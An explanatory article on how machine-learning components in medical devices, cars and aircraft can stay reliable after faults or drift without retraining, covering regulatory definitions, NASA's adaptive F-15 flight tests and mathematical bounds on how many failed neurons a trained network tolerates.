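# Reliability without retraining: machine learning in medical devices and vehicles

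## Faults, retraining and three meanings of "no retraining"

Reliability without retraining is the problem of keeping a machine safe and useful when something goes wrong, without changing what its software has learned. It arises wherever equipment that can hurt people relies on machine learning, such as insulin pumps that set their own dose, cars that brake based on camera images, robotaxis, and hospital programs that estimate which patients are likely to die. Engineers, regulators and researchers do not all mean the same thing by "no retraining".

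### Training, inference and deployment

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. In the most common form of training, a program feeds the function examples with known answers (such as scans with a radiologist's labels, or glucose readings paired with the reading an hour later), measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The program goes through all the examples, often many times. The makers then test the model on other data. The FDA, the US medical regulator, says that for medical products these test data should be independent of the training data.

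Inference means using the finished function to make a prediction from a new image or reading, without changing the weights. Deployment comes between training and everyday inference. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), uses the word for everything between market authorisation and first use, including installation and configuration at a hospital. Software engineers often use it more loosely for a model's whole working life, so "no learning after deployment" can be a much stricter requirement than it sounds.

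A model is also only one part of a device. IMDRF describes an automated insulin system in which a model may predict the user's blood glucose from sensor data, meals and planned exercise, while another function calculates the dose. A fault can start in either function, the sensor or the pump.

### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers have worked since 1980 on a common vocabulary for how systems go wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, so that its output behaviour is wrong. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong internal value. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a defect or a broken part.

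Suppose a stray particle flips one bit in the memory that holds a car's weights. The flipped bit is a fault. It stays dormant until a computation uses that weight and puts a wrong number, the error, into the network. The size of the error depends on which bit flipped. If the weight is 0.5 in the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. The tiny error disappears in the arithmetic, but the huge one may make the car brake on an empty road, which is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never reach the output. Fault tolerance, the ability to keep the output within its required accuracy although some parts have failed, depends on the fact that errors don't always lead to failures.

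They also separate fault tolerance from maintenance, which needs an outside agent such as a mechanic or a remote reload of the software. But they add that repair can count as fault tolerance in a larger system that includes the people doing the repair. If a carmaker sends new weights to its cars overnight, for example, that is fault tolerance in the system made up of the maker and its fleet, but not in any single car. Whether a system "works without retraining" therefore depends partly on what one counts as part of the system.

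### Broken parts, functional insufficiencies and drift

A broken component, such as a flipped bit, a dead sensor or a severed wire, is the simplest kind of fault. Retraining cannot repair the fault, but it can sometimes teach the rest of the system to work without the broken part, because further training can shift the work of lost units in a network to the remaining ones. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, treat this as well known, then ask how much damage a network can tolerate without retraining. Retraining would be an odd remedy for a flipped bit, since a clean copy of the old weights restores the model exactly. For a dead sensor, retraining can at best teach the model to use the remaining inputs, probably with some loss of accuracy.

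A functional insufficiency is a case that the system handles wrongly because its trained function is wrong there, even though no part of the system is broken. The term comes from the car industry, where it also covers gaps in the specification. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers hazards of this kind in its standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), and covers defective electronics and software in a separate series, ISO 26262. The 2022 standard's examples include a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and an algorithm that handles variations in sensor input poorly. It specifically names machine learning as a technology to which these examples are relevant.

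The line between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, which are design defects shared by every copy of the product. It treats them separately because they require different measures. Under ISO 26262, engineers assume the intended function is safe and look for ways the system could depart from it, whereas with a functional insufficiency they have to question whether the intended function itself is safe. ISO has since marked the 2022 edition for revision, so the wording may change.

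New data can often fix a functional insufficiency if the sensors detect what distinguishes the mishandled case and someone can supply the correct output for it. They do not help when the designers specified the wrong behaviour. If a car follows too closely because its specification sets too short a distance, the designers need to change the specification first.

Drift is a change in patients, equipment, roads or practice that makes a model less accurate than it was when its makers tested it, even though its weights have not changed. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) lists covariate, prior and concept shifts. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when a hospital begins to admit older patients. In a prior shift, the outcome becomes more or less common. In a concept shift, the relationship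 between inputs and outcomes changes, as when a new treatment makes a once deadly finding harmless. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses "drift" only for gradual change and "data shift" for the wider class. The FDA's definition of data drift does not specify how fast the change must be. This wider sense is more useful for safety, since a sudden change can do the same harm as a gradual one.

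New data are the natural remedy for drift, because the model was not trained on current conditions. They tend to come late, though, because somebody has to collect the new cases and wait for their outcomes.

Whether a mistake counts as drift or as a functional insufficiency can depend on timing, though the repair may well be the same. If a type of road barrier was already in use when the makers trained their model, and they left it out of the training data, the model has a functional insufficiency. If the highway authority introduced the barrier a year later, the mistake is due to drift.

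### What counts as retraining

Retraining means changing a model's learned weights with new data, by any method and at any time. People also use the word loosely for several other changes.

Recalibration adjusts a model's output probabilities without changing its weights. In the FDA's example, a model is well calibrated if about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% probability of breast cancer have the disease. If only 10 in 100 do, analysts can use recent records to fit a correction that turns 20% into 10%. This requires new data, but typically only to estimate one or two numbers. Recalibration can therefore correct the probabilities when a disease becomes rarer. The usual corrections keep patients in the same order of risk, however, so they cannot fix a model that has begun to rank the wrong patients highest.

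A software update need not involve any learning either. Programmers may correct a unit conversion, redraw a map, move the threshold at which an alarm sounds or bar a car from certain roads without changing the weights. An update may also install newly trained weights, and the owner cannot tell from the progress bar which kind it is. IMDRF similarly distinguishes customization, in which hospital staff adapt a device to their site by choosing among settings the maker has already validated, from localization, in which they retrain the model on local data.

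Learning in service goes furthest, because the deployed system changes its own weights or learned settings from the data it receives, without a new release. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) calls this continuous learning and defines it as incremental training on an ongoing basis during operation. The FDA's term "continual machine learning" is looser. It covers changes that developers typically validate through a defined process, so it could also include ordinary periodic retraining.

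A fixed model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. Medical regulators call it "locked", and the FDA adds that a locked model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA treated changes to locked algorithms as likely to need another review, so makers can replace a locked model with a new locked version.

### Three readings of "no retraining"

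Some people who demand reliability without retraining mean that a system must not relearn while it is operating. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui mean this when they write that critical applications, such as flight control, radar and electric cars, "cannot afford any additional learning at run-time". This engineering constraint follows from what the machine is doing at the time, so it would hold even without regulators. The maker can still retrain a copy of the model in a data centre while the car is on the road, and install the result when the car is parked.

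Regulators usually use "no retraining" to mean no relearning outside an approved procedure. This rule concerns authority and evidence, so it applies whatever the time of day. IMDRF accepts retraining as a response to drift "when necessary and with appropriate regulatory approval", and some regulators approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. A device that retrains itself overnight on its charger meets the engineering constraint against learning during operation, but still breaks the rule if nobody approved the procedure. A device with permission to learn in service follows the rule but not that constraint, and its makers have to show that learning during operation is safe in that particular product.

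"No retraining" can also mean that the weights must never change again. Few people defend this policy for all uses. In its guidance on risk management for medical devices with machine learning, ISO recognises that a model can need retraining after a period of use. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, observe that health care still relies mostly on static models and expect those models to need periodic updating. A maker can still adopt the policy for a single product, and IMDRF's draft has advice on labelling for models with no planned updates. The policy may be sensible for a device with a short life and a stable task, but it is much harder to defend for a robotaxi.

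### Four cases

A glucose sensor on an insulin pump begins to send readings that are far too high. The fault is in the sensor, the false reading inside the pump's software is an error, and the overdose that may follow is a failure. Retraining would not help, and forbidding it does the user no harm, because the model would have predicted correctly from a true reading. Learning in service could make matters worse, because a pump that tuned itself to recent readings would tune itself to false ones and might keep the adjustment after the user had fitted a new sensor. The user needs a new sensor and, until it is in place, a pump that detects the problem and stops relying on the readings.

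Mud on a car's camera is harder to classify, because the camera still works and ISO assigns the effects of weather and surroundings to both of its standards. ISO would call the mud a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a weakness of the system into a hazard. A model trained on images from dirty lenses may still read an image well through a thin film of mud, but training can't recover what a solid clod blocks. Training can still help the car recognise that the lens is blocked, so that it washes the lens, relies on its other sensors or stops. The maker has to do that training before the journey, and a car already on the road with a blocked lens needs the lens washed.

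A robotaxi drives up to a closed ramp and does not recognise the closure. Its sensors are clean and its electronics are working, so this is a functional insufficiency, and retraining is more promising here than in the other three cases. Labelled images of cones, barriers and signs at closed ramps may well teach the model to recognise closures. But the model may have detected every cone while the planning software had no rule for a row of cones across a ramp, or the map may have shown the ramp as open. (ISO includes map information in the search for functional insufficiencies.) Programmers could fix either of those problems without retraining the model, and the company could keep its cars off such ramps in the meantime. Under the engineering constraint, the car cannot learn at the ramp, but the company can retrain the model afterwards, test the new version and send it to the whole fleet.

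The last case is easy to mistake for drift. When a laboratory changes its reporting codes, a hospital's risk model can deteriorate overnight and the statistics of its inputs will change abruptly, even though the patients and their blood are the same as the day before. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes the same problem between hospitals, where two institutions can use different codes from one shared coding system for equivalent tests, and the mismatch is then mistaken for a difference between their patients. The solution is a corrected table that maps the new codes onto the old inputs. Davis and colleagues likewise count revised data standards among the problems that a technical correction can sometimes solve. Retraining would be a poor substitute, particularly if the new training records mixed old codes with new ones.

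When a new coding scheme divides diseases differently, no conversion table can restore a model's old inputs exactly, and retraining may be the only full fix. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (2023) reports on a model trained only on patients up to the end of 2013. Its accuracy in predicting heart failure and stroke declined gradually, then fell fast between October and December 2015, when diagnosis codes switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10. The coronavirus pandemic brought a new disease as well as new diagnosis codes, and those codes also degraded older models, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (2024).

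A laboratory can also change in ways that the codes do not show. Subasri and colleagues used records from seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicted death within two weeks. Two of the hospitals had switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the researchers found no resulting shift in the data. At another hospital, the number of tests for BNP and D-dimer, markers of heart failure and of blood clots, had changed. Those shifts lowered the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

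## Why a vehicle or medical device cannot stop to relearn

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui support their claim that critical systems cannot relearn at work with three references, then move on to their mathematics. The claim is plausible, but it rests on several separate premises, and these do not all hold for the same machines. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. After a fault, harm can arrive sooner than retraining could finish.
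2. The machine cannot avoid the harm by stopping, because stopping is dangerous too.
3. A single fault supplies too little labelled data to learn the right correction.
4. A system that has relearned is no longer the system its makers tested.

### Harm arrives faster than learning

In car engineering, the fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault in an electrical or electronic system and a possible hazardous event. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, take this definition from ISO 26262 and explain that the car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it before the interval ends.

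A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 3 m in 100 milliseconds and 1.8 km in a minute. If its steering motor locks with the wheels straight just as the road starts to bend, the car drifts out of the curve by roughly s²/2R, where s is the distance travelled and R is the radius of the bend. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. In a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, it crosses the line after about 41 m, or 1.4 seconds. If the fault instead makes the car swerve with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², it crosses the line in about 0.6 seconds. *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) sets preventing both lost steering and unnecessary steering as the safety goals for an automated car.

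In practice, engineers can set even tighter limits. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a BMW system that has 200 milliseconds to switch to a working backup after a failure. A car at 30 m/s travels 6 m in that time. Retraining a driving model, including labelling and testing, takes at least hours and often weeks, so it cannot be done within that limit.

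The interval is less exact than these figures suggest. Engineers can record when a fault occurs, but Jones and colleagues report that deciding when the hazardous event begins currently relies on subjective judgement. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility, and measure the time from the fault until the score passes a threshold. Somebody still has to choose that threshold, but no sensible choice would make the interval as long as an hour for a steering fault on a motorway.

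Medical devices vary much more than vehicles in how quickly a failure causes harm. A patient who cannot breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes of a ventilator stopping. Too much insulin usually takes longer to do harm, and a hospital risk score that has become slightly inaccurate might cause harm over months, which is plenty of time to retrain a small model.

Some learning is also very fast. In *Overcoming device unreliability with continuous learning in a population coding based computing system*, Mizrahi, Grollier and colleagues (2018) simulated a network of magnetic devices with 100 input and 100 output neurons and trained it to compute a sine function. They then disabled some of the neurons and let the learning continue. The network recovered in a few hundred steps, compared with thousands for its original training. At the paper's 10 microseconds a step, which excludes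 calculation time, recovery would take a few milliseconds, in which the car would move about 10 cm.

The recovered network was only as accurate as one that had started with the surviving neurons, but that would be good enough for many purposes. The bigger problem is that the simulation supplied the correct sine value at every step, while a car with a broken vision model has no source of correct answers. Much of the delay in retraining a driving model comes from determining the right answers and testing the result, so faster training would not remove that delay. The premise therefore holds for retraining in the usual sense, but fails when a system needs only a small adjustment and can measure its own error immediately.

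### Stopping is not always safe

A fail-safe system may shut down when it fails, but a fail-operational system must keep working. Schmid and colleagues explain that engineers need a fail-operational system when switching it off does not immediately lead to a safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021), following the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, treats the safe state as a property of the thing being controlled, not the computer. If an aircraft's computer shuts down, the aircraft may fall even though the computer itself is safe.

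An aircraft in flight is the clearest example of a vehicle that cannot stop to relearn. Many autopilots can disconnect and leave the flying to the pilot, but in some aircraft the pilot's stick has no mechanical link to the control surfaces, so it does nothing if all the flight computers stop.

A patient who depends on a ventilator is in danger as soon as it stops. The ventilator can safely sound an alarm and shut down only if someone is close enough to squeeze air into the patient's lungs by hand. With that person there, the hospital room as a whole is fail-operational, meaning that the patient still gets air after a fault, although the ventilator itself is not.

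A car in a motorway lane needs time and working controls to reach a safe state. Braking gently at 3 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 10 seconds and 150 m, and the car is then stopped in a lane with fast traffic behind it. In the BMW system, the engineers duplicated the steering and the brakes but not the engine, because a car whose engine fails can still steer and slow down. They also set a safety goal that automated driving must never switch itself off by mistake, and rated it ASIL D, the strictest safety grade in ISO 26262.

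Engineers do not agree on how much a fail-operational system must keep doing. Stolte and colleagues found that some authors require full function after a fault, while others require only enough to reach a safe state. Some use "fail-degraded" for a system that continues with reduced performance. The BMW design asks the driver to take over and slows the car if nobody does, so it would not meet the stricter definition.

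A backup could keep the aircraft or car going while the main model relearns, so that the machine never has to stop. But the backup then has to be reliable without relearning, because the safety of everyone on board depends on it. Schmid and colleagues note that the backup runs for a limited period with limited functions, and by the time a driving model had been retrained, the car should be parked at the roadside, where there is no time limit on relearning. The danger of stopping therefore shows only that some part of the machine must keep working without relearning, not that every part must.

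### One fault teaches too little

A robotaxi that waits 10 seconds in front of a closed ramp, with a camera taking 30 pictures a second, collects 300 images of the same ramp in the same light. These images alone aren't enough for a model to learn whether the cones, the sign or the truck parked behind them indicate that the ramp is closed. The images also have no labels. The car classified the ramp as open, so training on its own labels would reinforce that mistake.

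*Adaptive neural network flight control using both current and recorded data* (Chowdhary and Johnson, 2007) describes a rank-one limitation in neural networks that learn during flight. Suppose a network's output is Wᵀσ, where σ is the list of signals from its hidden neurons and W is a matrix of weights. If r is the list of current errors, the usual learning rule changes W by a multiple of σrᵀ. Every column of that matrix is a multiple of σ, so at any instant the network can learn only about the current combination of signals. With ten hidden signals, it needs at least ten sufficiently different situations to determine the weights, and a pilot who flies straight and level after the wing is damaged provides very few.

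A controller, however, produces its own labels. In an aircraft, the software computes how the aircraft should respond to the stick, the sensors measure how it does respond, and the difference is an error signal that arrives many times a second. Many control systems can therefore get labels without human annotation, provided that the sensors work and the machine moves enough to reveal what has changed.

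A camera model cannot learn from overlooking a pedestrian, because it gets no signal that it missed one. A program that predicts death within two weeks may have to wait the full two weeks to find out whether each prediction was right. For an insulin pump, a later glucose reading shows how good the prediction was, unless the glucose sensor itself is broken.

### The relearned system is not the one that was tested

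Makers test a model with one particular set of weights. New weights can change its behaviour in situations that have nothing to do with the fault. A robotaxi that learned at the ramp that cones mean "closed" might then stop at roadworks it used to drive through without trouble.

But a damaged machine isn't the one the makers tested either. An aircraft that has lost half a wing flies quite differently from an intact one, so the evidence from the original tests no longer applies, even if the weights are unchanged. This seems to be the hardest objection to answer, and there may be no full answer for damage that nobody foresaw.

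Engineers can test a fixed controller in advance for damage they can foresee. *Guidance and control of an airplane under severe structural damage* (2010) reports on a small unmanned aircraft at the Georgia Institute of Technology that flew stably with a quarter and with half of one wing missing, and could approach and land on its own. Its controller adjusted its settings according to a schedule based on measured airspeed, which requires no learning. In *Guidance and control of airplanes under actuator failures and severe structural damage* (2013), Chowdhary, Johnson and colleagues describe later tests in which the aircraft lost half of its right wing during flight. They report that either an ordinary linear controller or a learning network could control its attitude.

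A learning controller needs more testing than a fixed one because its behaviour depends on both the damage and everything it has learned so far. Engineers can narrow the possibilities by limiting the weights. They can sometimes prove that the errors will stay within a bound, as Chowdhary and Johnson did in 2007. But a bounded error can still be large enough to make an aircraft very hard to fly.

### NASA's learning F-15

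NASA and Boeing investigated these questions in the Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B fighter. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) recount its history in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*. The first flights used networks with preset weights to estimate how the aircraft would respond to its controls. In 2003 the software updated these estimates in flight, but the controller did not make full use of them. Learning networks acted directly on the controls only in the second phase, which had test flights from 2006 to 2008.

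Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe the second design. A conventional controller did most of the work. It compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model of a well-behaved aircraft and used simplified aerodynamics to calculate how far to move each control surface. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to its commands. Each network was essentially a weighted sum of its inputs. Every 0.0125 seconds, or 80 times a second, the software adjusted the weights. Leaving out a damping term, the rule was

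ΔW = −G × e × B × Δt

where e is the error, B is the input that belongs to the weight, Δt is the time step and G sets the speed of learning.

To restrain the learning, the engineers capped the size of the weights and gave the networks a dead zone, a range of small errors that caused no learning. They set the dead zone at 120% of the errors that appeared in simulated, moderately aggressive manoeuvres. Separate flight-critical processors held further limits and safety monitors.

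For the main test, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching moment and also made the aircraft roll. Two test pilots flew in formation and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

With a healthy aircraft, the pilots gave ratings of 2 and 3. With the stabilator frozen and the learning switched off, one pilot first gave ratings of 6 and 5. On later flights, both pilots gave ratings between 2 and 4, which Bosworth and Williams-Hayes call "disappointingly benign". The pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without noticing, so the networks had less to improve.

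Switching on the learning did not consistently improve the ratings. The aircraft generally responded better in pitch, and in one case the networks cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. But one pilot rated fine sideways control at 7 in two of the three versions of the failure. The aircraft had developed a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections keep a rocking motion going instead of damping it.

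The engineers traced the problem to a weight in the pitch network that fed rolling motion into the pitch commands. A stronger weight in the roll network would have offset it. In their mathematical model, changing the roll weight from −0.15 to −0.50 restored a normal roll response. This change never happened in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the roll network's dead zone, even during the oscillation. Formation flying is mainly a pitching task, so it gave the roll network little to learn from. A smaller dead zone would help but could also make the networks too sensitive.

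Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports a second test that went better. The team made the aircraft less stable by changing the movement of its canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones. They measured the phase margin, an angle that shows how much extra lag a control loop can take before it becomes unstable. At the most severe setting they flew with learning on, the margin was 46.3°, compared with 17.4° with learning off. Learning brought the margin almost back to the level measured at the mildest setting.

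The weights kept changing with further manoeuvres, though, and one reached its limit when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre. Bosworth warns that increasingly strong corrections could eventually excite vibrations in the aircraft's structure. The learning rule reduced tracking errors but did not account for the stability margin.

Emami and colleagues report significant improvements by 2009, after the team refined the networks, but also unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. NASA began another project that year, and one of its main aims was to verify adaptive controllers thoroughly.

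The F-15 tests show that a critical system can learn while it is running. The aircraft did not have to stop, and its networks learned from measured error instead of labels. In a typical formation run, the weights began to change as soon as the stabilator froze, and they settled after about a minute. During that minute, the conventional controller and the pilot kept the aircraft flying, so even this system did not rely on the networks' learning in the first moments after the failure.

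The tests are much weaker evidence that such learning is safe enough for ordinary service. They involved simulated failures and, in the formation flights, only two pilots. The engineers expected the three versions of the frozen stabilator to feel much the same in formation flight, but with learning on, the same pilot met the oscillation in two of them but not the third. This supports the worry about testing, because a team that tried only the third version would have missed the problem.

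### The paper behind the claim

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui write that stopping a network to repair it through new learning "is not an option for critical applications". For this they cite a patent for a radar processor, a paper on modelling how people drive electric vehicles, and a 2007 paper by Chowdhary and Johnson, which proposes a flight controller that learns during flight. The controller trains on current and stored data together, which overcomes the rank-one limitation and should help the aircraft fly a manoeuvre better the next time.

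In 2007 Chowdhary and Johnson tested the method in a detailed simulation of an unmanned helicopter. *Flight Test Validation of a Neural Network based Long Term Learning Adaptive Flight Controller* reports their later tests on the real helicopter. When the helicopter repeated a series of forward steps, they saw a "modest but noticeable improvement" in its errors, and the neural network's weights stayed bounded.

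El Mhamdi and Guerraoui may have cited the 2007 paper only to show that engineers use neural networks in flight control, and it is a reasonable citation for that. The paper is also consistent with their sentence about stopping, because the helicopter never stops to learn. But it is a counterexample to the broader claim in their abstract, which rules out any learning at run-time.

They do have one good defence, since their subject is broken neurons, whereas the networks in the F-15 and the helicopter were intact and compensated for changes in the aircraft or errors in its model. It is much less clear that a network can repair itself when the fault is in the computer that does the learning. Mizrahi and colleagues come closer to this case, but the learning procedure in their simulation remained undamaged.

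A vehicle or medical device cannot stop to relearn because harm can happen quickly and stopping is itself dangerous. These two reasons don't rule out adapting while running. Ruling that out would require showing either that the data are too poor to learn from or that nobody can provide adequate evidence for the result.

### Which systems the argument covers

| System | Does harm outrun learning? | Is stopping unsafe? | Does one fault give too little data? | Is the relearned version untested? |
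|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller | Yes for full retraining, not always for small adjustments | Yes | Often not, if the aircraft moves enough | Yes |
| Camera model in a moving car | Yes | Yes, until the car has parked | Yes | Yes |
| Ventilator controller | Yes for full retraining | Yes, unless staff take over | Less often, since sensors measure pressure and flow at once | Yes |
| Insulin pump | Often | Not at once, if the user can inject insulin | Sometimes, and the data mislead if the sensor is at fault | Yes |
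| Advisory hospital risk score | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, but many patients over months can supply enough | Yes |

The last column is the same for every system, but it is the easiest to change, because makers can test a new version before anyone relies on it. The makers of a flight controller that learns in the air would instead have to test the learning process and the limits on it in advance.

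The case against stopping to relearn is weakest for advisory software. If a risk score starts to rank the wrong patients highest, the hospital can switch it off, doctors can judge patients without it, and the maker can spend months on a new version. The argument then only justifies testing that version before using it.

Switching off a faulty program works only if doctors can still manage without it. If a hospital has cut its staff because software sorts the urgent scans, switching the software off may delay care for the patients it was meant to help. Somebody also has to notice the fault first, and a risk score can go wrong without any alarm or visible accident.

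## How many failed neurons a trained network can tolerate

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. One example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Networks arrange their neurons in layers, each of which feeds the next. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui ask how many neurons can fail, without retraining, before the network's output becomes too inaccurate. They assume nothing about how the network was first trained.

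A trained network can tolerate failed neurons only if it has more neurons than it needs. It usually does, because its designers know the function they want only at the training examples and so can't work out the smallest network that would do the job. Engineers call this surplus over-provisioning.

The theory covers two kinds of failure. A crashed neuron stops sending, and the next layer reads its output as 0. A Byzantine neuron, named after a classic problem in distributed computing, sends an arbitrary value, which can be much more harmful than a crash. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui treat neurons as separate parts that fail independently. This is realistic for neuromorphic chips, where every neuron is a physical circuit, but less so for ordinary processors, where many neurons share the same arithmetic units.

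The required error, ε, is the largest error the user can accept on any input. The achieved error, ε′, is the largest error the intact network makes. A network is over-provisioned if ε′ is smaller than ε, and failed neurons can then add up to ε − ε′ of error without the total exceeding ε.

### A single layer

Suppose a network has one layer of N neurons, whose outputs y₁, y₂ and so on all lie between 0 and 1. It multiplies each by an output weight and adds them up:

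output = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N

When a neuron crashes, its term disappears from the sum. No term can be larger than w_m, the largest output weight (ignoring signs), so N_fail crashes move the output by at most N_fail × w_m. The intact network was within ε′ of the right answer, so the damaged one is within ε′ + N_fail × w_m. That stays within ε as long as

N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m

If ε is 0.10 and ε′ is 0.04, crashed neurons can add up to 0.06 to the network's error. If the largest output weight is 0.01, each crash adds at most 0.01, so the network tolerates the crash of any 6 neurons.

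The designers could split every neuron into two copies, each with half the output weight. The output stays the same, the largest weight falls to 0.005, and the network tolerates 12 crashes. But the number of neurons also doubles. If the network had 100 neurons at first, it could lose 6 of 100 before the split and 12 of 200 after it, which is 6% in both cases. Splitting therefore increases the number of crashes the network can tolerate but not, in the worst case, the share of neurons it can lose.

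El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that the bound is tight, meaning that no larger number of crashes can be guaranteed safe from ε, ε′ and w_m alone. In the worst case, the crashed neurons have the largest weights and all send values close to 1, on an input where the intact network's error is already at its maximum and in the same direction as the error the crashes cause. A network may have no such input, and would then tolerate more crashes than the formula allows.

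In practice, ε′ is hard to determine. Anyone with the weights can look up w_m, but ε′ is the largest error over every possible input, and the makers of a camera model know its errors only on labelled images. For such a model, the theorem limits how far crashes can move the output, but not how far the resulting output is from the truth.

### Several layers

In a deeper network, the error from a failed neuron passes through the later layers, which can shrink it or amplify it. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui limit the total effect with a quantity they call Fep, for forward error propagation:

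Fep = C × Σ_l [ f_l × K^(L−l) × w_out × Π_k (N_k − f_k) × w_k ]

The sum runs over all layers l from 1 to L, and the product runs over the layers k that come after layer l.

- f_l is the number of failed neurons in layer l.
- N_k − f_k is the number of neurons still working in layer k. Each of them passes on the errors it receives.
- w_k is the largest weight on the connections into layer k, and w_out is the largest weight between the last layer and the output.
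- K is the steepest slope of the activation function, also called its Lipschitz constant. If a neuron's input changes by some amount, its output changes by at most K times that amount. For the standard sigmoid, K is 1/4.
- C is the largest value a failed neuron can send. For crashes C is 1, because a crash can remove at most a full-strength signal.

The network tolerates the failures if Fep is smaller than ε − ε′.

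An example network has two layers, with K = 1/4, 100 neurons in the second layer, weights of up to 0.1 into that layer and output weights of up to 0.01. A crash in the first layer changes the input of each second-layer neuron by up to 0.1, and the activation function reduces this to 0.025. All 100 neurons pass the change on with a weight of up to 0.01, so the output moves by up to 100 × 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.025. A crash in the second layer removes one term from the final sum and moves the output by at most 0.01. If the output may move by up to 0.06, the network can lose two neurons from the first layer and one from the second, for which Fep is 0.0595. It is not guaranteed to survive three crashes in the first layer, which could move the output by up to 0.075.

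The early crash does more harm because the second layer multiplies its error by up to 100 × 0.1 × 1/4 = 2.5. If this factor were below 1, early crashes would do less harm than later ones. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports that early layers were more fragile than later ones in experiments on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, as Fep predicts when the factor is above 1.

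### Neurons that send wrong values

A single Byzantine neuron can make any network's output arbitrarily wrong if there is no limit on the values it can send. With an output weight of 0.01, a neuron that sends 1,000 moves the output by 10. Over-provisioning by splitting the neuron into two copies, each with half the output weight, doesn't help, because a faulty copy could send 2,000.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume a maximum value C, which they justify by the limited capacity of biological synapses. Their proof has a small error here, because it uses the value that the faulty neuron sends instead of how far that value is from the correct one. A neuron that should send 1 and sends −C is wrong by C + 1, so a careful designer would set C to the largest possible deviation. The results for crashes are sound.

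The theory also covers broken connections. A connection is dead if its weight has become 0, and Byzantine if a bit in its stored weight has flipped. Digital memory alone does not keep C small, because one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Designers can reduce Fep by choosing a gentler activation function (a smaller K) or smaller weights, but both make learning harder. A gentle slope makes each neuron worse at telling similar inputs apart, so training may take longer or need more neurons. Smaller weights also require more neurons to reach the same sum, and a larger network needs more data to avoid memorising its training examples. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) looked for this trade-off in networks that read handwritten digits. Training time varied so much between runs that its standard deviation was about as large as its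 mean. The only clear result was that training did not converge when K was close to 0 or above 1.

### Random failures

Wear and radiation damage neurons regardless of their importance, so assuming the worst case is often too pessimistic. But testing every combination of failures is impractical. El Mhamdi and colleagues needed about two months of computing, or roughly 10¹¹ runs, to test every combination of up to 5 crashed neurons out of 48 on 60,000 images. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways for a chip to lose 50 of its 150 neurons.

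Replacing the largest weights in the formula with average ones gives a limit on the expected error when neurons crash at random. In tiny random networks with an unbounded activation function, the worst set of crashes did about 100 times as much damage on the worst input as on an average input.

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) shows that computing the expected error from failed neurons to a fixed accuracy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every network. The paper gives an approximation for networks with wide layers, in which neighbouring neurons do similar things and failures are rare. In these networks, the variance of the error falls in proportion to the width of the layer, but the average error does not.

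Splitting neurons leaves the tolerated share of crashes at 6%, but makes random crashes far less likely to exceed it. Suppose each neuron crashes independently with a probability of 1%. The network with 100 neurons then exceeds its limit of 6 crashes about once in 14,000 cases. With 200 neurons and a limit of 12, this happens about once in 6 million cases.

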